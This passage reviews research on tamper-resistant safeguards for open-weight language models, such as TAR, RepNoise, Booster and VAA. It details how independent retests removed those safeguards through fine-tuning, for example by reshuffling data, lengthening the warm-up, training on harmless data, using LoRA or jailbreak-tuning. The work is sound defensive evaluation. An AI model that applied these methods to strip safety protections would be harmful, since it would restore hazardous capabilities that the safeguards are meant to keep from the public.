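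*Token Buncher* (2025), which presents a defence against attacks that use reinforcement learning, puts one harmful fine-tuning run at 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours. It puts instruction tuning from scratch, which it treats as the attacker's alternative, at 500 to 2,560. If patches forced an attacker to try forty combinations of settings before one worked, the search would take about 73 GPU-hours at 1.83 each. That is forty times as long as a single run, but still about a seventh of the lowest figure for instruction tuning from scratch. It might deter someone acting on a whim, but not a determined attacker. Patches would do more for security if the only attacks that still worked took hundreds of GPU-hours, but the R→F experiment didn't measure how much compute the least demanding of those attacks needed.

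Another argument for patching is that it lets researchers measure progress, which Tamirisa and colleagues propose doing by the number and strength of the attacks a defence withstands. In the earlier version, TAR withstood 23 of 24 attacks on suppressed knowledge in chemistry and 21 of 24 in cybersecurity, where older defences failed most of the tests. Such a count shows partial improvement, which the field needs to track because its first safeguards could be removed in a few steps.

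But the count depends on which attacks are on the list. A model that withstands every full-parameter attack and no LoRA attack would score 26 out of 28 on the earlier list of biology attacks, but 14 out of 28 on a list split evenly between the two types. Many attacks on the earlier list also come in pairs that differ only by a doubling of the learning rate, so a count of attack families withstood would be harder to inflate than a count of single attacks.

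Patching also changes what the count measures, because R→F was no longer a held-out attack once it joined the simulated ones. Both R→F attacks are still included in the 26-attack mean, though leaving them out only changes the patched model's mean from 35.2% to 35.7%. The effect would grow with every patch, and a developer who patched every failure on the list could reach a perfect score with no held-out attacks left. Developers can avoid this by finding new test attacks after each patch, but that takes work and gets harder as the obvious ones run out.

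Qi and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that tests of such defences can easily make safeguards seem more durable than they are. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats that they have examined rigorously. By that standard, the R→F result supports a claim about full-parameter attacks on suppressed biology knowledge in one model, but not yet the prediction about PEFT.

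Even a perfect patch can't protect models that people have already downloaded, and a patch may take a long time to arrive. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that LoRA attacks got past TAR, and they predicted an easy fix, but the February 2025 version still doesn't include one. They may have had more urgent work, and the absence of a patch is not evidence that one would fail. But if a developer had released a model protected by TAR in the meantime, attackers could have read about the LoRA weakness in the paper and exploited it.

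## Independent retests of published defences

TAR's developers chose most of the attacks they tested it against. Qi and colleagues repeated some of those tests with small changes, and did the same for a second defence, RepNoise. Both defences often failed, sometimes when the only change was the order of the attacker's training examples.

Rosati and colleagues published Representation Noising (RepNoise) in 2024. It trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer, with the aim of removing the harmful information while preserving the model's ordinary abilities. The researchers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after being fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They ran their main tests at three learning rates and acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence.

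Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the two teams had released, and checked their own versions of the code with both teams. They used only fine-tuning, mostly under conditions that the teams had claimed to cover, so most of the failures are evidence against the original claims.

In the table, RepNoise's score is a harmfulness rating from a classifier. TAR's is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the undefended model gets about 71% and random guessing gets 25%. Some entries are in words because Qi and colleagues plotted most of their scores instead of listing them.

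| Change | Defence | Before the change | After the change | New attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of examples | RepNoise | Over 90% refusals | Worst of five runs about as harmful as the undefended model, at two of three learning rates | No |
| Order of examples | TAR | Near chance for two attacks, about 45% for a third | Worst of five runs above 60% for all three | No, with a qualification discussed below |
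| Training code | RepNoise | Varied between runs | Consistently as harmful as the undefended model | No |
| Training code | TAR | Varied between runs | Generally higher and steadier | No |
| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | Varied, sometimes near chance | Consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy | Yes |
| Training data | RepNoise | Mostly refused before any attack | Largely complied after training on 100 harmless examples | Yes |
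| Training data | TAR | 28% before any attack | Largely recovered after training on text the model was meant to keep | Partly |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | TAR | About 45% | Largely recovered | No, the developers had run it |
| Prompt format | TAR, first release | 24% | Above 45% | No, it involves no fine-tuning |

### Running the same attack again

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples, and a different order produces a slightly different model. RepNoise's developers turned shuffling off, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues reproduced that result, then turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, but at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as a model with no defence.

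They did the same with three full-parameter attacks on TAR, each 1,000 steps long. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third partly succeeded. Those results also fell within the range of the new results, but at least one run of each attack restored more than 60% accuracy.

In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found similar variability under both full-parameter fine-tuning and PEFT. TAR resisted attacks better than models without safeguards did, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Some variation is expected with LoRA because one of its two added matrices is initialised randomly. Full-parameter fine-tuning always starts from the released weights, so its variation must come from something else, such as the order of the data.

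An attacker can repeat an attack until it works, and Zhang treats even a single success as a critical security risk. But if an attack works in one run out of five, a developer who runs it only once has an 80% chance of recording it as blocked.

These repetitions show that the developers had counted some attacks as blocked when the defence blocked them only some of the time. They don't test whether a defence generalises to other attack families.

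### Different training code

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, keeping the data, learning rates and length of training the same. Attacks on RepNoise then succeeded consistently.

A fault in the original program may explain part of the difference. It computed the loss on every token, including the padding added to short examples, so some of the attacker's training went into predicting padding. The replacement computed the loss only on the answers. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of this fault, because the original always chose the most likely next token when generating answers, while the replacement sampled with some randomness.

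RepNoise's training and test data also overlapped. About 75% of the test questions appeared in the data for training the defence and for attacking it. This could have distorted the score in either direction, since both the defender and the attacker had trained on test questions. Qi and colleagues built new sets that shared no examples, with 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between RepNoise and the undefended model after an attack.

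For TAR, answer generation could not affect the comparison, because the test only checks which of four options the model rates highest. The attacks were still generally steadier and more successful with the Hugging Face program. Changing the software in this way repeats the same attack rather than creating a new one, and an attacker would probably start with the Hugging Face program anyway because it is popular.

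### A small change to the learning rate

Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts very low and rises gradually to its full value. None of TAR's six simulated biology attacks had a warm-up, although its developers did test TAR against attacks with a short one. When Qi and colleagues repeated one of these attacks, the results varied widely between runs. They then lengthened the warm-up and let the learning rate decline gradually afterwards, and the attack succeeded consistently with practically the same amount of computation.

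To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradients during each attack. Without enough warm-up, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these large early updates damage the model, which would explain why the attacker gets little use out of it. Starting with smaller steps avoids the damage. TAR's protection may therefore depend on the fact that its simulated attacks all begin at the full learning rate.

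Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem during development. When they trained TAR only to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, but it stayed low at later steps. They then trained the model to keep its predictions as uncertain as possible throughout the simulated attack. In one of their tests, the attacker's loss then stayed high for all 1,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the explanation from the retest, since a model badly damaged at the start could well stay at a high loss for a long time.

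The longer warm-up makes this a new attack, but it is very close to attacks the developers had already tried, with the same data, optimiser, peak learning rate and number of steps. Although TAR had generalised from 64 simulated steps to much longer attacks, this modest change to the schedule got past it.

### Harmless data and LoRA

In the most informative new attacks, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on two different sets of 100 harmless examples, and both times the model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. Like the unlearning methods that ten unrelated examples broke, RepNoise must have hidden much of the information instead of removing it. These attacks needed about 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, more than the smaller attacks that RepNoise's developers had used but fewer than the larger ones.

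RepNoise's developers had warned that it might work only against data similar to its training data, so its failure on harmless data shows a lack of generalisation but doesn't contradict their claims. Tamirisa and colleagues, who tested RepNoise as a competitor to TAR, also found that it did poorly on unfamiliar data. They used five attacks based on 541 harmful conversations, with learning rates no higher than those in RepNoise's own tests. The attacks raised the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from 18.8% to 74.5%. The undefended model in the same comparison ended at 72.5%, but it was a Llama 3 model and RepNoise's was a Llama 2 model, so the two figures don't show how much RepNoise helped.

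Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on biology text that its developers had meant it to retain, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. This result is harder to interpret than the one for RepNoise. TAR's developers had already tested attacks with the same text and reported that TAR resisted nearly all of them, so the retest's longer warm-up may have mattered more than the data. The developers had also used a language model to sort the biology text into what to keep and what to suppress, and it could have put some relevant material in the text to keep.

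Another result from the same experiments makes it more likely that the knowledge was still in the model. Under some settings and random seeds, training the biology version of TAR on biology text also restored its accuracy on chemical and cybersecurity questions. Biology text is unlikely to have taught the model facts about cybersecurity, so the defence had probably disrupted the model's ability to answer many kinds of question, and the attack repaired it.

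Retesting TAR with LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning confirmed the weakness that TAR's developers had already reported. Both of the LoRA attacks in the developers' own biology tests had got past TAR, and Qi and colleagues argue that, for security, these two failures deserved more emphasis than the average.

### A weakness that needed no fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also recovered some of the knowledge in TAR's first biology model without changing its weights. The model scored 24% on the standard WMDP test, which presents each question as plain text and checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. It scored above 45% when they formatted the same questions as chat messages and had people or GPT-4o grade its full answers. Adding only the usual start-of-text marker raised its score on the standard test to 39.8%.

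The low score before the attack had therefore overstated how much the model had forgotten. Scores after fine-tuning can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because the test treats a model as ignorant if it knows an answer but doesn't produce it in the expected format.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to the retain set in their training data, which included a collection of instructions and answers containing a lot of the hazardous subject matter. One part of the training was therefore preserving knowledge that another part was meant to suppress. The collection's request-and-reply format may explain why the knowledge came back when the test used a chat format, although Tamirisa and colleagues don't suggest this.

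The developers cleaned the data, retrained the model with the same method and settings, and released the new version in October 2024. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the weakness was gone, with the new model scoring between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats they tried. At the developers' request, they also used this version for the fine-tuning results above, so the contaminated data can't have caused those failures.

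The second version of TAR, however, often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and used another language model to calculate how improbable the answers were. This measure, called perplexity, is lower for fluent text. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second.

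Both versions had also lost other abilities. On a test of school mathematics, the undefended model scored 74.4%, the first version 1.5% and the second 4.8%. On programming, the undefended model scored 54.7%, the first version 4.0% and the second 21.1%. The second version also complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 22.2% without the defence. TAR's developers had relied mainly on MMLU to measure general ability, and MMLU scores fell much less, from 65.7% to 55.0%.

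### When test attacks repeat the training

The second correction matters more for generalisation. Tamirisa and colleagues had set random seeds to control the order of the data, but Hugging Face's software for distributing data across several processors replaced them with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks presented the examples only in orders the simulated attacks had already used.

The simplest test attack on the biology model used the same data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size as one of the attacks simulated in training. A simulated attack of 64 steps with 64 examples per step covers 4,096 examples, about two-thirds of the 6,046 available. If both attacks also present the examples in the same order, the first 64 steps of the test can repeat the simulated attack, and only the later steps are new.

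TAR's developers were only partly right to describe many of the attacks as unseen. A different optimiser or learning rate would have made an attack partly new, but none of these attacks tested whether TAR could cope with an unfamiliar order of examples, and the order turned out to matter.

The qualification in the table concerns data order. For RepNoise, shuffling the data only repeated the original test. For TAR, the retest used data orders that were not used in training, so the failures also show a lack of generalisation, although hardly anyone would consider a new data order a different attack.

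Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variability after correcting the fault. They ran one 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, and then the runs diverged. They report the same consistency at 500 steps for nearly all their other attacks. In the first version of their paper, they had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

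The current version of the paper limits its biology tests to 500 steps and averages three runs of each attack. An average could hide one successful run in three, but only when it is well above chance. If three runs average 27% and none falls below 25%, the highest possible score for one of them is

3 × 27 − 2 × 25 = 31%

The claim about 500 steps is therefore fairly well supported for the attacks that average close to chance. But it is much narrower than the original claim, and an attacker can continue to 1,000 steps with little extra compute.

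The corrected tests also don't show whether TAR can withstand a 500-step attack with the longer warm-up. Of the 26 biology attacks in the current version, 21 have no warm-up, three have the short one, and two restart the learning rate periodically. Qi and colleagues used their schedule in attacks of 1,000 steps, so TAR might still hold for 500.

### How far the failures generalise

One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence withstands every attack of a certain kind. The retests refuted such claims for both defences, using attacks that the defences' developers had already tried. Qi and colleagues compare defences to safes, which can be rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers only those conditions, and a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is long enough. A better claim for TAR would likewise specify the fine-tuning methods, schedules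 and number of steps for which it holds.

The retests are much weaker evidence about whether any defence can generalise. They covered two similar defences, RepNoise and TAR, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. TAR first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does, and then trains the model against simulated attacks. If noise-like activations are easy to restore, both defences would fail for the same reason, and a defence built differently might not. Qi and colleagues say that further work might make these defences more durable, and that the methods may already make attacks harder in some cases.

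After these retests, the obvious next patch for TAR would be to add attacks with a longer warm-up to the simulated ones, as its developers did with R→F. The model might then resist that warm-up schedule, but the schedule could no longer serve as a held-out attack.

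## Tests that search over attack settings or train for longer

Qi and colleagues retested two defences, changing the attack settings by hand. Two studies from 2026 were far broader. Hossain and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging settings of each attack, and Zloczower and colleagues kept one attack running for thousands of steps. Almost every defence failed in both studies, though a few may not have worked in the first place.

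### Thousands of attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Sixteen had no added defence. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different defences, including TAR. For these five, the researchers used the weights released by each defence's developers.

They ran nine attacks on each model. Two train on harmless text, as a well-meaning developer might, one with full-parameter fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Six train on harmful requests and answers: full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, training on a French translation of the same data, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which add jailbreak-style wording to the training examples. The ninth adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt rather than the weights, so it isn't really a fine-tuning attack.

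For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, the program ran 40 trials per model, or 6,720 in total. It varied the learning rate, the number of steps, the schedule, the prompt format and (for LoRA) the rank, and it used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Hossain and colleagues then threw out every trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth and kept the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The ninth attack needs seven or eight times as much computation, so they ran it with fixed settings.

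The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the jailbreak-tuning attacks did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. A tester who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven, though not by much on average, since full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81.

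Some models looked more resistant than they were. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Larger models did no better in a preliminary test with 30 trials each. Under a LoRA attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The larger models had no added defence, so the test can't show whether defences work better at that size.

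The true worst cases may be higher than these figures. The program maximised the StrongREJECT score without regard to MMLU-Pro, so it probably used some of the 40 trials on settings that ruined the model. It also kept the amount of harmful data fixed at 1,350 examples. In a side experiment on one model, Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000, and the best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Including three optimisers in the search made no difference.

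### How TAR did

Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, from 0.88 to 0.76. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR's developers had not simulated jailbreak-tuning or attacks in French, so some of its protection generalised.

But the TAR model was also much less capable before anyone attacked it. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and 10% for random guessing. Part of the gap came from formatting, because the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the responses instead, the score rose only to 24%.

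TAR's lower capability complicates the comparison of worst cases, because a weaker model can get a lower harmfulness score without being any safer. The limit on lost ability was also relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model qualified with about 16% on MMLU-Pro, while an attacked undefended model needed about 40%. The most harmful TAR model was therefore probably less useful to an attacker than its harmfulness score of 0.76 suggests. The released TAR model was also less useful to other users.

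TAR looks better on average than in the worst case. Its average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This gap of 0.35 is nearly three times the worst-case gap, although some of the difference may come from the change of grader, as the averages use a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores. TAR's worst-case score might also have been higher with a longer warm-up, which Qi and colleagues needed to break TAR consistently. The settings that Hossain and colleagues searched did not include warm-up.

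None of the other four released defences helped much against malicious attacks. One of them, CRL, made harmless fine-tuning less damaging, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks its average was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

### Seven rebuilt defences

Hossain and colleagues also wrote or adapted code for seven defences, applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models, and ran the same search. They first checked each rebuilt defence in a simpler test. The averages in the last column of this table are StrongREJECT scores over the malicious attacks.

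| Defence | What it does | Simpler check | Result of the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Makes a simulated harmful training step less effective | Cut StrongREJECT from 0.18 to 0.03 after a LoRA attack | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| CRL | Moves the model's internal representations of harmful prompts close together | Cut the success of jailbreak prompts from 15% to 5% | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
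| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | Cut StrongREJECT from 0.58 to 0.37 after a LoRA attack | Average of at least 0.70; MMLU-Pro collapsed on both Llama models |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons linked to safety | No benefit, even with the original code | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Worked against an attack with 10 examples | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
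| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing the activations in selected layers | 7% harmful answers when a tenth of the attack data was harmful | Average of at least 0.70; MMLU-Pro collapsed on both Llama models |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | Cut StrongREJECT from 0.760 to 0.717 over five attacks | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two |

A defence that fails a broad search has failed to generalise only if it worked against some narrower attack. Booster, CTRL, SDD and T-Vaccine each worked against a narrower attack, at least in part. RSN-Tune's result is uninformative because Hossain and colleagues could not get it to work at all. The check on CRL used jailbreak prompts, which CRL is designed to resist, so its failure against fine-tuning is unsurprising.

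The rebuilt versions also differed from the originals in places. Hossain and colleagues trained CTRL for 5 passes through the data instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget too much, and they raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold because the published rate had little effect. CTRL's score on MMLU-Pro collapsed to about 8%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without CTRL's rewriting, left the model at 3%, so the collapse was not specific to CTRL's method.

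### Tuning defences against one weak attack

Developers could reasonably object to these results because most of the defences ran with the settings from their original papers, which may not suit newer models, and several were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two defences against one weak attack, then tested them against that type of attack and a much stronger one. This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of fitting a defence to a known attack.

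One of the two was Booster, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. It trains the model to minimise

f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)]

Here f(w) is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and h(w) is the loss on harmful answers. The vector g is the gradient of h, and dividing it by its length ‖g‖ means that the simulated step always has length α. The bracket measures how much one harmful training step would improve the model's harmful answers. Booster tries to keep this improvement small, and λ sets how hard it tries. When α is small,

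h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖

so Booster mainly makes the harmful loss flatter around the released weights. Nothing in the formula covers what happens further away, where the loss could be as steep as ever.

Booster's performance depends heavily on α and λ. In the original tests, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of harmful answers after an attack from 8.3% to 72.4%, compared with 33.7% for a model with no defence. It was therefore fair to tune both settings for Booster.

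The other defence was TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR from a different research group's code. It simulates one step with the plain optimiser, while the original TAR simulates 64 steps with a version of Adam. Results for TAR-V are therefore only loosely relevant to TAR.

Both the weak and the strong attack used LoRA. The weak attack had at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. At 16 examples per step, that is 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The strong attack trained on 1,350 examples, all harmful, for up to 1,024 steps.

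For each of three models, the experiment went as follows:

1. Search for the most damaging version of the weak attack on the undefended model, using 40 trials.
2. Keep that attack fixed and try 30 combinations of settings for the defence. Choose the one with the lowest post-attack score.
3. Search again for the best weak attack and the best strong attack, this time on the defended model.

The second step is effectively a patch, since it adjusts the defence to lower the score under one known attack. It worked best for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where the score under the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. It helped less elsewhere, with Booster's score on Llama-3-8B falling from 0.56 to 0.41 and TAR-V's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct falling from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of the six combinations of defence and model, the tuned version also lost less general ability than the default one. For Booster on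 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

Under the strong attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, scored 0.82 or higher on every model. The same kind of LoRA attack averaged 0.81 across all 21 models in the main tests, so the tuned defences gave essentially no protection.

The patch did generalise a little. The score of 0.07 comes from the new search in the third step, so the tuned Booster model also withstood weak attacks with other learning rates, schedules and prompt formats, although the developers had tuned it against only one weak attack. That could be useful to a company running a fine-tuning service, which can cap the number of steps and screen out most harmful data, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore such limits.

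The experiment is less conclusive about why the protection disappeared. The defences may have become too specialised in the weak attack, or neither method may be able to withstand 1,350 harmful examples however it is tuned. Tuning the defences against the strong attack would separate these explanations. If the score then fell, the original failure would be one of generalisation; otherwise, the methods would be too weak. Hossain and colleagues changed the length of the attack and the share of harmful data together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. They also didn't test a different attack of similar strength, such as 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on data that is 2% harmful, which would have been a purer test of generalisation.

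Booster's original results point towards the second explanation. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned defended models on harmless tasks mixed with some harmful examples, then measured the percentage of harmful answers.

| Attack data | With Booster | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 8.3% | 33.7% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 25.5% | 61.7% |
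| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 50.9% | 75.3% |

In the last attack, which contained 250 harmful examples, the defended model gave harmful answers about half the time. Huang and colleagues say that models with defences applied before fine-tuning commonly give more harmful answers as the share of harmful data grows. An attack with 1,350 harmful examples and no other data is well beyond the range in which Booster's developers had seen Booster work.

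### Four models of the attacker

Each of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed assumes a limited attacker. They sorted the defences by the formula each minimises in training and found four templates. Every template starts from an ordinary training loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones. The templates differ in how they represent a future attack.

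The first template, which covers six of the fifteen defences, asks the model to stay safe when something disturbs it slightly:

maximum of L_align(θ + δ) over every allowed disturbance δ, plus λL_c(θ)

L_c is the loss on harmless tasks. The disturbance δ may apply to the weights or to the activations inside the model, but the defender limits its size. The model therefore keeps refusing within a region around the released weights, but the defender has not trained it to be safe if an attacker moves the weights outside that region.

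Defences of the second type try to remove the information that harmful answers depend on. They minimise

L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training increases it. The term R is low when the activations on harmful text have little usable structure, though an attacker's training can build new structure. RepNoise is a defence of this type.

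In the third template, the defender simulates an attack during training and penalises its outcome:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack

Booster and TAR both fit this formula. Booster simulates a single attack step, and R measures how much that step helped the attacker. TAR simulates many steps. The length and type of the simulated attack limit both defences.

The fourth template adds a term that ties harmful behaviour to ordinary ability, so that training on harmful answers should also ruin the model. SDD, from the table of rebuilt defences, is one of two examples. It depends on a link that the defender trained into the model, and further training may undo that link.

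The categories overlap somewhat. One of the fifteen defences combines the second and third templates. Zloczower and colleagues list another, AntiDote, under the first but also discuss it under the third because it trains against generated LoRA corrections. They propose that continued training carries the model out of the protected region, but they present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim to have established it for every defence.

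The classification also can't predict how soon a defence will fail. A defender who simulates a short attack during training may still get protection against longer ones, as TAR's developers did, so defenders have to measure how far the protection extends.

### Three epochs of the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Three of the defences follow the first template, two follow the third, one follows the fourth and none follows the second.

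The attack was a plain one. It used LoRA on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection, and went through them three times (three epochs), which took 3,375 steps. The researchers ran it at three learning rates on every defended model, for a total of

6 defences × 4 models × 3 learning rates = 72 runs

Another 12 runs used the undefended models for comparison. In each run, the model was saved at 21 points and tested at each one for its StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests and its accuracy on 600 general multiple-choice questions. Because the data and objective never changed during a run, any loss of protection came from more of the same training.

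All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. These scores can't be compared directly with the worst cases from the search over settings, because the two studies used different requests and different graders for their main results. When Hossain and colleagues applied both types of grader to the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its average score over the malicious attacks was 0.85 with one and 0.76 with the other.

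A rise in all 72 runs is weak evidence that the defences failed, because even a rise of 0.022 counts, and a defence could still be worth having if it slowed the attack or stopped it halfway. Comparing defended and undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made no practical difference, as the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

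The defences also did little to delay the attacks. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues had set out to test whether protection would survive longer training, but many of the defended models had little protection left after the first third of the attack.

The early part of each run may make the defences look slower to break than they are. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so the model saved after 100 steps had been trained at much lower learning rates than it would have been in an attack planned to last only 100 steps. An attacker with limited compute would choose a shorter schedule.

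In some runs, the attack did not reduce the model's general ability. With Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations, the score on Llama-2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy on the general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. The defence may have suppressed some general ability that the attack then restored, much as training on biology text restored TAR's answers on other subjects.

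### The exceptions

The best result came from Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), which belongs to the first template. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that harmful fine-tuning tends to break the same refusals first, whatever the task or the share of harmful data. These vulnerable examples are a minority, so ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, gives them too little weight.

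VAA begins with a trial attack on a model that has had ordinary safety training. The developers record which safety examples the model fails at any point, and sort the examples into a vulnerable group and a robust one. They then train the model again from these groups. At each step, the program tends to pick the group with the higher loss, shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises that group's loss fastest, and trains the model to give safe answers from there. The training objective for each group i is

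(1 − λ)ℓᵢ(θ) + λℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the group's loss and εᵢ is the shift. The constant λ grows from 0 to 1, so training starts out normally and ends entirely on shifted weights. VAA therefore minimises a worst case rather than an average, but it is the worst case over two groups of safety examples. The attack is still represented by a small shift in the weights.

With VAA, Zephyr's StrongREJECT score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate or any point in the three epochs, which is the clearest success in either study. However, the defended model scored only 42.5% on the general questions before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. If guessing scores about 25%, the defence had removed more than half of the model's above-chance accuracy. By the end of the attack at the highest learning rate, the defended model's accuracy had fallen to 37.8%.

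It is hard to know how much of the resistance came from VAA and how much from damage to the model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one random seed and one order of examples, and used only LoRA. They acknowledge that VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack. A search over attack settings, like the one Hossain and colleagues ran, would be a more demanding test, but neither study ran one on VAA.

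VAA also behaved quite differently on other models. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended model ended as harmful as the undefended one. On Qwen3 at that learning rate, the score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on the general questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. That run left the attacker with a nearly useless model, though they could have stopped earlier and kept a version from around the peak. A defence can resist an attack on one model and fail against the same attack on another, so success on Zephyr is weak evidence about VAA in general.

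Capability fell in some other runs too. With CTRAP, which trains the model to collapse after a simulated harmful step, harmfulness on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. An attacker would probably accept that loss, because the model still scored well above guessing and had become about as harmful as the attacked Llama-3.1 models.

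### Defences outside their original setting

Booster and VAA were never meant for an attacker with 9,000 harmful examples. Both papers study a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, most of it harmless. In Booster's standard test, the customer uploads 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and the company goes through them 20 times. The model therefore trains on a harmful example

100 × 20 = 2,000 times

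The figure is 100 × 5 = 500 in VAA's standard test and 9,000 × 3 = 27,000 in the three-epoch attack, which is 13.5 times Booster's figure and 54 times VAA's. The increase in training steps is much smaller, with 3,375 in the three-epoch attack compared with 2,000 for Booster and 625 for VAA.

This changes what the 72 runs test. Only the length of training varied within each run, but the attack was longer than the tests that the defences had originally passed, and it used only harmful data. A developer could fairly say that Booster failed because of the concentration of harmful data. That would excuse the failure for fine-tuning services, but it wouldn't make Booster any safer for open weights, since an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to mix in harmless data.

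Chen and colleagues had themselves reported that harmful answers from a Llama model with VAA rose from 14.6% of requests after one epoch of their standard attack to 20.0% after five. Without a defence, the figures were 27.7% and 32.9%. The researchers say that VAA reduces the damage from fine-tuning but doesn't entirely prevent it.

Chen and colleagues also incidentally tested whether Booster generalises from LoRA to full-parameter fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had used only LoRA, and across four fine-tuning tasks, 14.6% of the defended model's answers were harmful, compared with 30.0% for the undefended model. When Chen and colleagues ran the same four tasks with full-parameter fine-tuning, Booster no longer helped, with 34.8% harmful answers compared with 34.5% for no defence. The change of fine-tuning method may not be the only cause, because they were comparing Booster with their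 own method and also used a higher learning rate and less safety data. TAR had the opposite weakness, resisting full-parameter fine-tuning better than LoRA.

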